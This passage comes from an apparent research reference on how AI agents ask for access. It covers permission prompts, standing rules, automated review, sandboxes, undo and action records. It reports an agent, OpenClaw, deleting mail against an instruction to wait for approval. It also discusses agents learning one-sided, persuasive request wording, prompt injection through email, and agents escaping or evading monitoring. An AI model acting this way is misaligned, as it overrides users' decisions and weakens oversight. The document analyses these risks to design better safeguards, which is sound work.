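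Those extra refusals can cost much more than the time the pause takes. If the ten-second delay changed refusals of an agent's requests as much as it did in the permission experiment, it would prevent about $1.58 of harm per prompt. But at $5 per refused harmless request, it would also cause about $1.69 of rework, even before counting the wait. Retyping would have a net benefit of about 47 cents per prompt before counting the typing time, and 17 seconds of typing would cancel it. Both designs would be more worthwhile if the possible loss were larger, so the case for forcing a pause is strongest before rare, serious actions.

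Irritation matters mainly because of how users respond to it. Busse and colleagues report that participants in the earlier research widely found retyping annoying. But people don't dislike every interruption, since 77% of Zhou's participants disagreed that checks during a task disrupted their flow. Those checks were infrequent and often revealed a real error, unlike most permission prompts.

Many users of coding agents already turn off at least some prompts, and a forced pause gives them another reason to do so. Suppose the pause doubled the catch rate from 14% to 28%, but half of the users responded by approving everything automatically. The overall catch rate would return to 14%, assuming those users had been as careful as the rest. A study that measured only the people who kept the prompts would show that they were safer but miss the harm to everyone else.

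### The missing experiment

None of the studies here tested making people pause before answering a working agent's permission prompts. The permission experiment used a browser game and showed each person one dialog, and the repetition experiments used artificial instructions. The experiments with agents measured trust, task results or time, but not whether people refused dangerous access.

A direct test would randomly assign regular users of an agent to get ordinary prompts, a timed delay, a required action, or a question to answer before they see the request. It would run for several weeks during their normal work, with occasional simulated dangerous requests that do nothing if approved. Researchers would need to measure refusals of both dangerous and harmless requests, the time spent, and where people look during the delay. The results should still include users who turn the prompts off.

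If each person saw one dangerous request, the study would need roughly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 20%. Showing each person more dangerous requests would reduce that number, but it could also make them more alert than in ordinary use.

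## What can replace asking the user every time?

Designers can reduce permission prompts by having someone else decide, or by having the user decide earlier or later. The table compares five ways to do this. Products often combine them.

| Approach | Who decides | When | What the user sees | What the user can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | The user | Before the agent starts | Prompts for anything set to "ask" | Future permissions, by changing the rule |
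| Predicted permissions | A model of the user's preferences | When the agent requests data | Requests the model is unsure about | Future sharing, but not past sharing |
| Automated review | A model that judges each action | Just before the action | Some of the blocked actions | Depends on the action |
| Limited or reversible workspace | Whoever sets the boundary | Before the agent starts | Requests to go outside the boundary | Changes to anything with a saved copy |
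| Records | The user | After the action | What the agent did | Whatever is still reversible |

### Standing rules

A standing rule lets people decide before they are busy with a task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether this protects them better. In the experiment, 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of errands and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

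One group allowed or refused each action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Per-action approval (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | Standing rules (35 people) |
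|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting the rules.

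The participants rarely used their rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The group faced 245 overreach actions, and "ask" rules sent 199 of them to the user, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so users had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

It's less clear why this group approved so much. People who strongly objected to a kind of action may have set it to "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But that can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of this group's overreach actions ran even when the total includes blocked actions, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the group saw fewer prompts. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the assistant was already under control, although all three groups reported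 feeling a similarly high level of control.

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points, so the later recruits don't seem to have caused it. But that comparison includes only 16 people with standing rules.

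Users may have wanted some of the overreach. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which a traveller might well appreciate. Excluding that action, users approved 32% of overreach prompts under per-action approval and 61% under standing rules, so the gap remains. Participants also weren't risking their own money or messages, and might have been more careful if they had been.

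Firmer rules would have blocked more overreach. Every action involving private information was overreach, so if all 35 people had chosen "never" for that category, their rules would have blocked 54% of overreach without blocking any necessary action. But they couldn't have known this when they set the rules. In a category such as spending money, which covers both the airport ride and the lounge pass, neither "allow" nor "never" is right every time.

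Standing rules also depend on software that recognises which actions they cover. Yan assigned the categories by hand for the experiment, then separately tested a language model that sorted tools into categories from their descriptions. In that test, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the others. A rule about one specific command avoids much of this difficulty. For example, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban commands that delete a folder and everything in it, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic.

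### Predicting the user's answer

A system could also learn a user's preferences from earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 203 US adults who imagined they were training a personal assistant. For each request, participants decided whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as a social security number with a tax service. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no just this once and be asked again next time.

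On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%. More than half of their answers therefore left the next decision open, much like the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment.

Wu and colleagues then trained a model on the "always" and "never" answers. It combined a language model, which was given some of the user's other answers, with a recommendation-system technique that finds people who have made similar choices. The model correctly predicted 85.1% of the answers withheld from it. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed.

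People had allowed 69% of these requests, so a system that approved everything would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a user's earlier answers, the model was right slightly less often, 66.9% of the time. With answers from one to four earlier tasks, it was right 77.7% of the time. But accuracy counts wrongful approvals and wrongful denials equally, and approving everything would have shared all the data that people wanted to withhold.

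The model was more accurate when it was confident, reaching 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where its confidence was highest. If a product decided only those requests automatically, a user who would otherwise get 100 prompts would still get 74, and the model would make one or two mistakes among the other 26.

Errors also varied by domain, type of data and user. The model wrongly granted 23.3% of the requests people had refused in the social domain, and wrongly refused 28.3% of those they had allowed in finance. It correctly predicted every answer about fitness goals but only 59.1% of those about payment details. Its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users it predicted worst. Someone whose choices vary a lot, or who cares mainly about financial data, could therefore find the model less reliable than its overall accuracy of 85% suggests.

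The test measured whether the model agreed with people, not whether their choices were wise. Participants often agreed to share data that a task didn't require. When they mistakenly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model trained on choices like these would learn to repeat the mistakes.

Approvals from everyday use could be worse training data than this study's survey answers, because users may approve prompts out of fatigue rather than preference. The survey warned participants to be careful. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a model that approved everything, including harmful requests, would predict their answers with 97% accuracy.

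Yan's experiment shows that people may approve actions of a kind they earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants considered examples of similar actions and said whether the assistant should take them automatically, ask first or never take them. In the standing-rules group, 56 overreach prompts matched an example the same person had marked "never", and people approved 24 of those prompts. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the details, while others might have clicked without much thought. A system that learned only from the clicks would treat both kinds of approval as permission to take similar actions in future.

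### Automated review

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default a week later for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans. On 22 October, it said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The extension brought automated review to many people who don't write software.

The August announcement cited the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which automated review stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the severity of any harm on a 10-point scale, where 7 was equivalent to deleting rows from a company's live database, and graded how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred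 in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind its systems flagged. If they flagged sessions with automated review more than about 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be more common under automated review overall. For example:

| Hypothetical figures | Manual approval | Automated review |
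|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged | 100 per 100,000 | 300 per 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| All sessions with serious unrequested harm (flagged ones only) | 6.3 per 100,000 | 7.2 per 100,000 |

Nothing in the announcement suggests that the flagging rates differed this much. But Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than under the previous default, and the safety systems have more to flag when the agent does more in a session.

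The two groups of users may also have been doing different work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who normally uses automated review but checks each action by hand for work on production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. If many people do this, manual approval will be associated with more serious harm simply because people use it for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

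The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the company doesn't report whether people checked the model's grades. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence for automated review, because the testers and the automated reviewer judged the same commands.

The effect of automated review also depends on what happens when the reviewer objects. In Yan's experiment, the model passed all seven overreach actions to users, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions: the airport ride and two harmless deletions. When its reviewer objects, Claude Code usually blocks the action, and Claude then looks for another approach or asks the user. This relies less on the user's attention, but a mistaken block can delay legitimate work.

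Michael and Roesner point out that the commercial agents they tested tend to offer automated review as the only alternative to constant prompts, and users can't always control it. Some customers do adjust it. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Customer stories like this one are marketing, but they give examples of people combining automated review with firm rules and manual checks.

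### Limiting what the agent can reach

Another approach is to restrict what the agent can do, so that less depends on judging each action correctly. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox, a restricted environment in which Claude Code can change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Within those limits, the agent can run commands without asking. If it tries to go beyond them, the user gets a prompt.

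The limits on internet access and on changing files are both necessary. An agent with unrestricted internet access could send out any secret it can read, and one that can change files anywhere could alter the system to escape the network restriction. The operating system enforces both limits on the agent's own commands and on any program the agent starts.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It may also make the remaining prompts easier to take seriously. Suppose 2 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and both reach outside the sandbox. With an 84% reduction, 160 prompts would remain, and the harmful share would rise from 0.2% to 1.25%. Research on the low-prevalence effect suggests that people would be somewhat less likely to miss the harmful ones. But the user gets no prompt for a harmful action inside the sandbox, such as overwriting good work in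 the project folder.

Limits like these also require less expertise from users. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that people who aren't programmers shouldn't have to judge whether a command is safe. Claude Cowork, which is meant for general office work, therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user selects and any outside services they connect. A folder can be read-only, fully editable, or editable without permission to delete.

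Someone still has to choose the boundary well. If a user shares an entire documents folder so an agent can update one spreadsheet, the agent can read everything else in the folder.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk. An agent with any internet access can still leak what it can read, and it can damage any project files it is allowed to edit. Isolation also doesn't stop the product from sending the user's prompts and the files Claude reads to Anthropic for processing, so it doesn't help people who hesitate because they don't want the company to have their data.

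Isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, companies' security software could no longer monitor the agent's activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### When an action can be undone

If an agent's actions are reversible, the user can let it work and correct mistakes later. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

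- Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

A sent email fails the third condition even if the sender deletes it.

They also drafted a catalogue of 536 tools that agents can use. By their labels, 333 tools change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, 115 make irreversible changes and only 31 make changes that can be fully undone. The others include tools whose changes someone can make up for at a known cost and tools whose changes are hard to recover from.

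The labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the catalogue. Where they differed, Sufi usually rated the tool as harder to reverse. The catalogue also counts how many tools exist, not how often agents use them, so it is compatible with Anthropic's finding that less than 1% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible.

Even a complete backup doesn't guarantee a safe undo. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change every time. Software that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the later one. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file for a person to fix.

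An action can also be reversible in one program but not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. A product therefore can't assume that closing a tab is always reversible.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences. For instance, restoring a file on the user's computer doesn't withdraw a version that the agent has already published. The paper also argues for more review before actions that are harder to repair. Designers can't assume that agents can reverse their effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored information, found some way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to reverse outside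 effects such as payments.

An undo also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Let u be the chance that the user notices the harm and can fully reverse it, and let R be the cost of doing so. As before, p is the chance that an action is harmful and L is the loss if nobody reverses it. Then:

expected loss per action = p × [u × R + (1 − u) × L]

In the earlier invented example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000 gives an expected loss of $5 without an undo. If reversing the harm costs $50 and users manage it 80% of the time, the expected loss falls to $1.04. If they manage it only 20% of the time, the expected loss is $4.01. A leaked medical record can't be made private again, so u, the chance of reversing the harm, is zero.

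### Finding out what the agent did

Users are more likely to notice a problem if they can see what the agent changed. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a user's computer. Most used such agents or were considering them, and some were experts who had deployed them. Many worried that an agent might install software, change settings or leave something running without their knowledge. "Afterward I may have no idea what else it changed," one said. Some doubted that uninstalling the agent would remove everything it had added.

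Peng and Li then designed AgentTrace, a prototype display that shows a completed task in five ways:

- a timeline of the agent's steps
- the files, accounts and other resources it touched
- the permissions under which it acted
- what prompted each action, such as the user's request or text on a web page
- changes that remain after the task

Twelve other people examined three tasks using AgentTrace and an ordinary summary with a simplified log. In one task, the agent had got a program to run but also changed the computer's settings.

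| Average result | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the agent's actions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified (out of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of plan for cleaning up (out of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Feeling of control (out of 7) | 3.4 | 5.8 |

With the summary, people often knew the task had succeeded but missed its side effects. Their clean-up plans were also vague, for example "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named the specific settings or programs to check.

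These improvements are large, but the test was small and favoured AgentTrace in some ways. The participants knew to look for problems, whereas a user whose task has succeeded may never open the record. They also examined the same three tasks with both displays and could have remembered some answers, although varying the order should have limited any advantage to one display. If the simplified log left out some side effects, part of the improvement came from extra information rather than a better display.

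Peng and Li report how many risky actions people found, but not how many harmless ones they wrongly flagged, so a display that made everything look suspicious could also have scored well. They describe the result as better-calibrated trust, but they measured it by asking participants to rate their own judgement. In the study of Magentic-UI, a new display made people more confident when they accepted wrong answers. However, AgentTrace improved people's answers to factual questions, so it probably did more than reassure them.

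AgentTrace was also a mock-up, so the test doesn't show whether a working product could capture everything an agent does. A program the agent starts might change files without the agent recording it. The explanations of why the agent acted would be even harder to get right, and some participants already found that view confusing in the prototype.

A good record of an assistant's actions can limit some harm that nobody can reverse. If the assistant exposes a password, the user can check the record to see which one to change. Other people may need the information too, such as someone whose private message the assistant forwarded. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier so that anyone affected can challenge the action without access to the user's account.

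## How should an agent ask for access?

However many prompts a product removes, some requests for access will still reach the user, and how the agent asks affects how the user responds. An agent can ask early or late, request more than the task needs, and describe the risk fairly or unfairly. On the hardest tasks in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Users may treat the way an agent asks as evidence of whether it deserves access, but it isn't always good evidence.

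### Requests that come too early

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two commercial ones, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Participants had 20 minutes for each task, which was to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a talk, or work out how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most got reasonable results and were impressed, sometimes even when the agent failed.

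The researchers nevertheless concluded that the agents presumed users' trust before showing they were competent or secure. When Operator made slides, for example, it repeatedly asked people to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides. "You have not even given me anything yet," one participant said. One user expected to see an outline and some designs first. The request also confused people, who thought Operator was telling them to make the slides themselves.

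Another participant didn't want to give an agent their Google account details. A third trusted the agent less because it planned a trip without asking whether they wanted one bed or two. Between them, the agents asked for passwords too soon and skipped harmless questions that would have shown attention to what the user wanted.

Shome and colleagues didn't count how many people felt this way or vary when the sign-in request appeared. Their study therefore shows that an early request can put people off, but not that a later one would help them better judge how much to trust the agent. A good outline is evidence that the agent can make slides, but it is little evidence that the agent will handle a Google account safely, and a malicious agent could produce one too.

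The researchers recommend that the user and the agent agree on a plan before work starts, including the tools the agent will use and what the user will have to do. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans about as readily as good ones, so a plan may not help users spot mistakes. Users could still learn from the plan about a sign-in request before they have spent 20 minutes on the task.

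Showing some work first is harder for the mailbox assistant, because it can't find receipts without seeing any mail. It could start with a few receipts that the user forwards, then request more access if the result looks useful.

### When people want to be consulted

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Apple, examined what people want from agents that click and type for them. Twenty employees of a large technology company gave instructions to what seemed to be an agent in a web browser, but a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. The participants did six tasks on a shopping or holiday-rental site. In some tasks, the "agent" made a mistake, spent money or contacted another person.

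Participants consistently wanted the agent to get explicit permission before doing anything irreversible, such as buying something they couldn't cancel. They also wanted it to ask before contacting people. One found it "a bit scary" when the agent was about to start a voice call with customer service. They were more relaxed about smaller matters, and one expected people to let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked correctly a few times.

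Participants considered more than the size of the possible loss. One would want to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time because they didn't know the process, even though little was at stake. Another wanted the agent to get approval before doing anything outside the browser, such as turning on a microphone. When a request was ambiguous, some people were happy for the agent to guess if a wrong guess would hardly matter, while others wanted it to stop and ask.

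These preferences can conflict. One participant didn't want to hear from the agent until the last click of a purchase, after it had logged in and added a payment method. That would protect against an unwanted purchase, but the agent would already have the password and card details. An agent that asks before irreversible actions therefore still needs to ask before it gets broad access.

The study also can't show that people decide well when an agent consults them the way they want. The participants, who worked in technology and already knew something about such agents, were describing what they would like. People in the habituation experiments also knew what they were supposed to check, but many stopped checking it.

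One participant thought an agent that asked "are you sure?" before spending money would seem to have some logic limiting how it used their information. This inference is natural but weak. Suppose half of all agents are careful and ask before 90% of risky actions, while the rest ask before 60%. Seeing an agent ask once should raise a user's estimate that it is careful from 50% to 60%. Seeing it take one risky action without asking should lower the estimate to 20%. A failure to ask therefore deserves much more weight than a question, but users may never notice it.

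### What the companies ask of their agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out the values and judgment that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. The table compares the constitution as of May 2026 with guidance from OpenAI's equivalent, the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025).

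| | Claude's constitution | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within the task | Interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally; mention other bugs, but don't necessarily fix them | Stay within bounds |
| When to ask | When a request is genuinely ambiguous, but no more than necessary on simple tasks | When an action depends on assumptions about what the user intends |
| Serious consequences | Don't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked | Control side effects |

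OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, publishing the new version on 29 October 2026. The new version groups the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Another is harm minimization, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the October 2025 guidance is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach.

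The guidance on staying within the task also applies to requests for access. An assistant that asks for permission to delete mail when it only needs to list receipts is interpreting its task too liberally, in the constitution's terms. In OpenAI's terms, it is making a harmful side effect possible for no benefit.

The two companies differ more on when to ask. Anthropic starts from whether the request is ambiguous, and OpenAI from whether the action would be wrong if the model had misunderstood the user. For example, "clear out my old mail" could mean archiving or deleting. Under OpenAI's test, the agent could search for old messages without asking, because a search is harmless either way, but it should ask before deleting them. Under Anthropic's test, the ambiguity is itself a reason to ask, which Claude would weigh against the disruption to the user. A sensible model might still act the same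 way under both tests.

Both companies also want their agents to avoid needless questions. The constitution lists excessive check-ins on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

Anthropic says that a user's confirmation isn't enough to justify severe or irreversible harm. Claude shouldn't refuse every irreversible action, though, because the constitution also tells it to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and someone may have good reasons to delete ten years of their own mail. Claude therefore has to judge whether an irreversible action is also harmful.

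If an agent relies on judgment, users will find it harder to predict when it will ask. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they accept that rules make more sense when mistakes are severe enough to make predictability critical. That reasoning supports a firm rule about deleting mail, even if judgment works better for choosing a file name.

### Who should write the request?

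The agent usually has the most information about an action it is about to take. It has the user's instructions, the steps so far and the reason for the next one. The permission system may have only a label such as "full mailbox access". An agent can therefore write a much more useful request than a fixed dialog provides.

An agent needs approval to continue, and its wording can make approval more likely even if it has no intention to deceive. If a company trains an agent to complete tasks, and refused requests lead to failed tasks, training may favour whatever wording people approve. An agent that wrongly concludes it needs to delete mail can also mislead people, because its sincere explanation will be based on the same error. If a hidden instruction in an email has taken control of the agent, the attacker is in effect writing the request.

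A believable reason can greatly improve an agent's chance of getting access. In the dormitory experiment, lone passers-by let the robot in far more often when it appeared to be delivering food.

The signal detection table from the start of this reference shows how persuasive wording could do harm while seeming to help. If the wording turned the "fairly lenient" reviewer into the "very lenient" one, the approval rate would rise from 93.2% to 99.3% and users would refuse fewer harmless requests, but the catch rate would fall from 69.1% to 30.9%. A company that tracked only approvals and completed tasks would consider the new wording an improvement.

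Under the constitution, Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive people. That helps with false statements, but users would find it hard to notice when an accurate request is one-sided.

Shome and colleagues cite an experiment in which people over-relied on a language model less often when it expressed uncertainty. It could therefore help for an agent to say when it isn't sure it needs the access. The agent's explanation seems worth keeping, as long as the user can tell it apart from facts that the software has checked.

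### Two requests for the same mailbox

Here is a persuasive request for full access to a mailbox, from an assistant whose task is to list November's travel receipts:

> Your expense claim is due at six, and I can have your receipts ready in a minute. I just need to connect to your email so I don't miss any. You can disconnect me whenever you like.

Every sentence could be true, but the request adds time pressure, and "just" makes the access sound small. "Connect" doesn't reveal that the assistant could send and delete mail. The last sentence suggests that the user can undo the decision, although disconnecting the assistant wouldn't bring back a sent message.

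A neutral request for the same access might be:

> You asked for a list of November's travel receipts. The assistant is requesting full access to your mailbox until you revoke it, but the task only requires reading November's mail. With full access, it could read, send and permanently delete any message, and you can't undo sending or deletion. A message from a stranger could also trick the assistant into misusing this access. You can allow full access, allow it to read November's mail only, or refuse and forward the receipts yourself.

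The table shows what the neutral request must contain and where each part should come from.

| The request must state | Best source |
|---|---|
| What the user asked for | The user's own words, copied by the product |
| What the access allows, including powers the task doesn't need | The permission system |
| How long the access lasts | The permission system |
| What the user can't undo | The product's designers |
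| How someone could misuse the access | The product's designers |
| Why the agent needs the access | The agent, labelled as its own explanation |
| What else the user could do | The agent or the product, after checking that the option works |

The neutral example gives no reason for requesting the extra powers because none exists. If the agent had to fill in a reason, it might write "to organise your receipts". A user could compare this with the original task and notice that nobody had asked for organising.

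It is harder to choose who should decide what the task requires. The permission system has no information about the task, and the agent has an interest in the answer. A separate model could compare the user's words with the requested powers without seeing the agent's explanation, so the agent couldn't persuade it. That model could still be wrong, so the user should be able to see how it reached its answer.

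Permission requests shown by software can also be inaccurate. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork's dialog for deleting files was misleading about how long the permission lasted.

No wording is neutral. A list of dangers encourages refusal, and the order of the buttons might too. A company could compare two styles of request by showing people harmful and harmless requests in each style and checking which one better helps them tell the two apart.

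The neutral request is also 80 words long, and many people wouldn't read it all. It's that long mostly because the assistant asks for too much access. If it had requested only what it needed, the dialog could have been: "Allow the assistant to read your mail from November? It can't send or delete anything." The dialog would still need a warning if the assistant could pass on what it read, for example through a web browser. If the mail service didn't offer access to a single month, the product would have to enforce that limit itself.

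### A promise to ask

An agent can also agree to ask and then fail to ask. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described one case in posts on X. Yue had told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action without approval. It began deleting mail anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

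Yue explained that the inbox was too large for the agent's working memory. OpenClaw condensed the earlier conversation to make room and dropped the instruction to wait. The same approach had worked well on a smaller test inbox.

Yue reasonably trusted the agent because it had followed the instruction before, but it had done so when the instruction still fitted in memory. In Lee and See's terms, the trust lacked specificity, because it didn't change when the task did. Yue made this mistake despite working professionally on making AI systems do what people intend.

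The instruction to confirm worked only if the agent remembered and followed it, and nothing outside the agent checked that it did. A limit that the system enforces doesn't depend on the agent's memory. If OpenClaw's access had excluded deletion, the mail service would have rejected the attempt. If separate software had held each deletion until Yue approved it, Yue would have been prompted before anything was deleted, even if the agent forgot the instruction.

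If the agent asked before every deletion, clearing a large inbox could take hundreds of prompts, and the user's attention would fade again. It would be better to have the agent prepare one list for the user to approve, then allow the software to delete only the messages on it. Moving the messages to a recoverable bin first would also leave time to correct mistakes.

The incident also shows why a stop control has to work from wherever the user is. Some participants in Shome and colleagues' study wanted a pause or stop button, but one participant in Cheng and colleagues' study pointed out that such a button isn't enough if the user isn't watching.

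Companies' published guidance has the same weakness as Yue's instruction, because it describes what a model should do but doesn't prevent it from doing something else. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. Some products therefore add checks outside the agent. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the company lets users set rules for its always-on agents, called dots, and runs a separate check before the agents act. A separate check can still misjudge an action, but it doesn't depend on the agent asking first.

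Enforced limits can also have gaps, as with the email drafts Claude created without approval. An agent that can't delete mail through its email connection might still do so by opening the mailbox in a browser, if the user is signed in there, so the limit has to cover every way the agent could take the action.

A permission request should make clear whether a limit is a promise about the agent's behaviour, such as "The assistant won't delete anything", or a block enforced by software. "The assistant can't delete anything" is true only if the software blocks deletion by every route. The product should display "can't" only after verifying the block, and the agent shouldn't be able to write that line itself.
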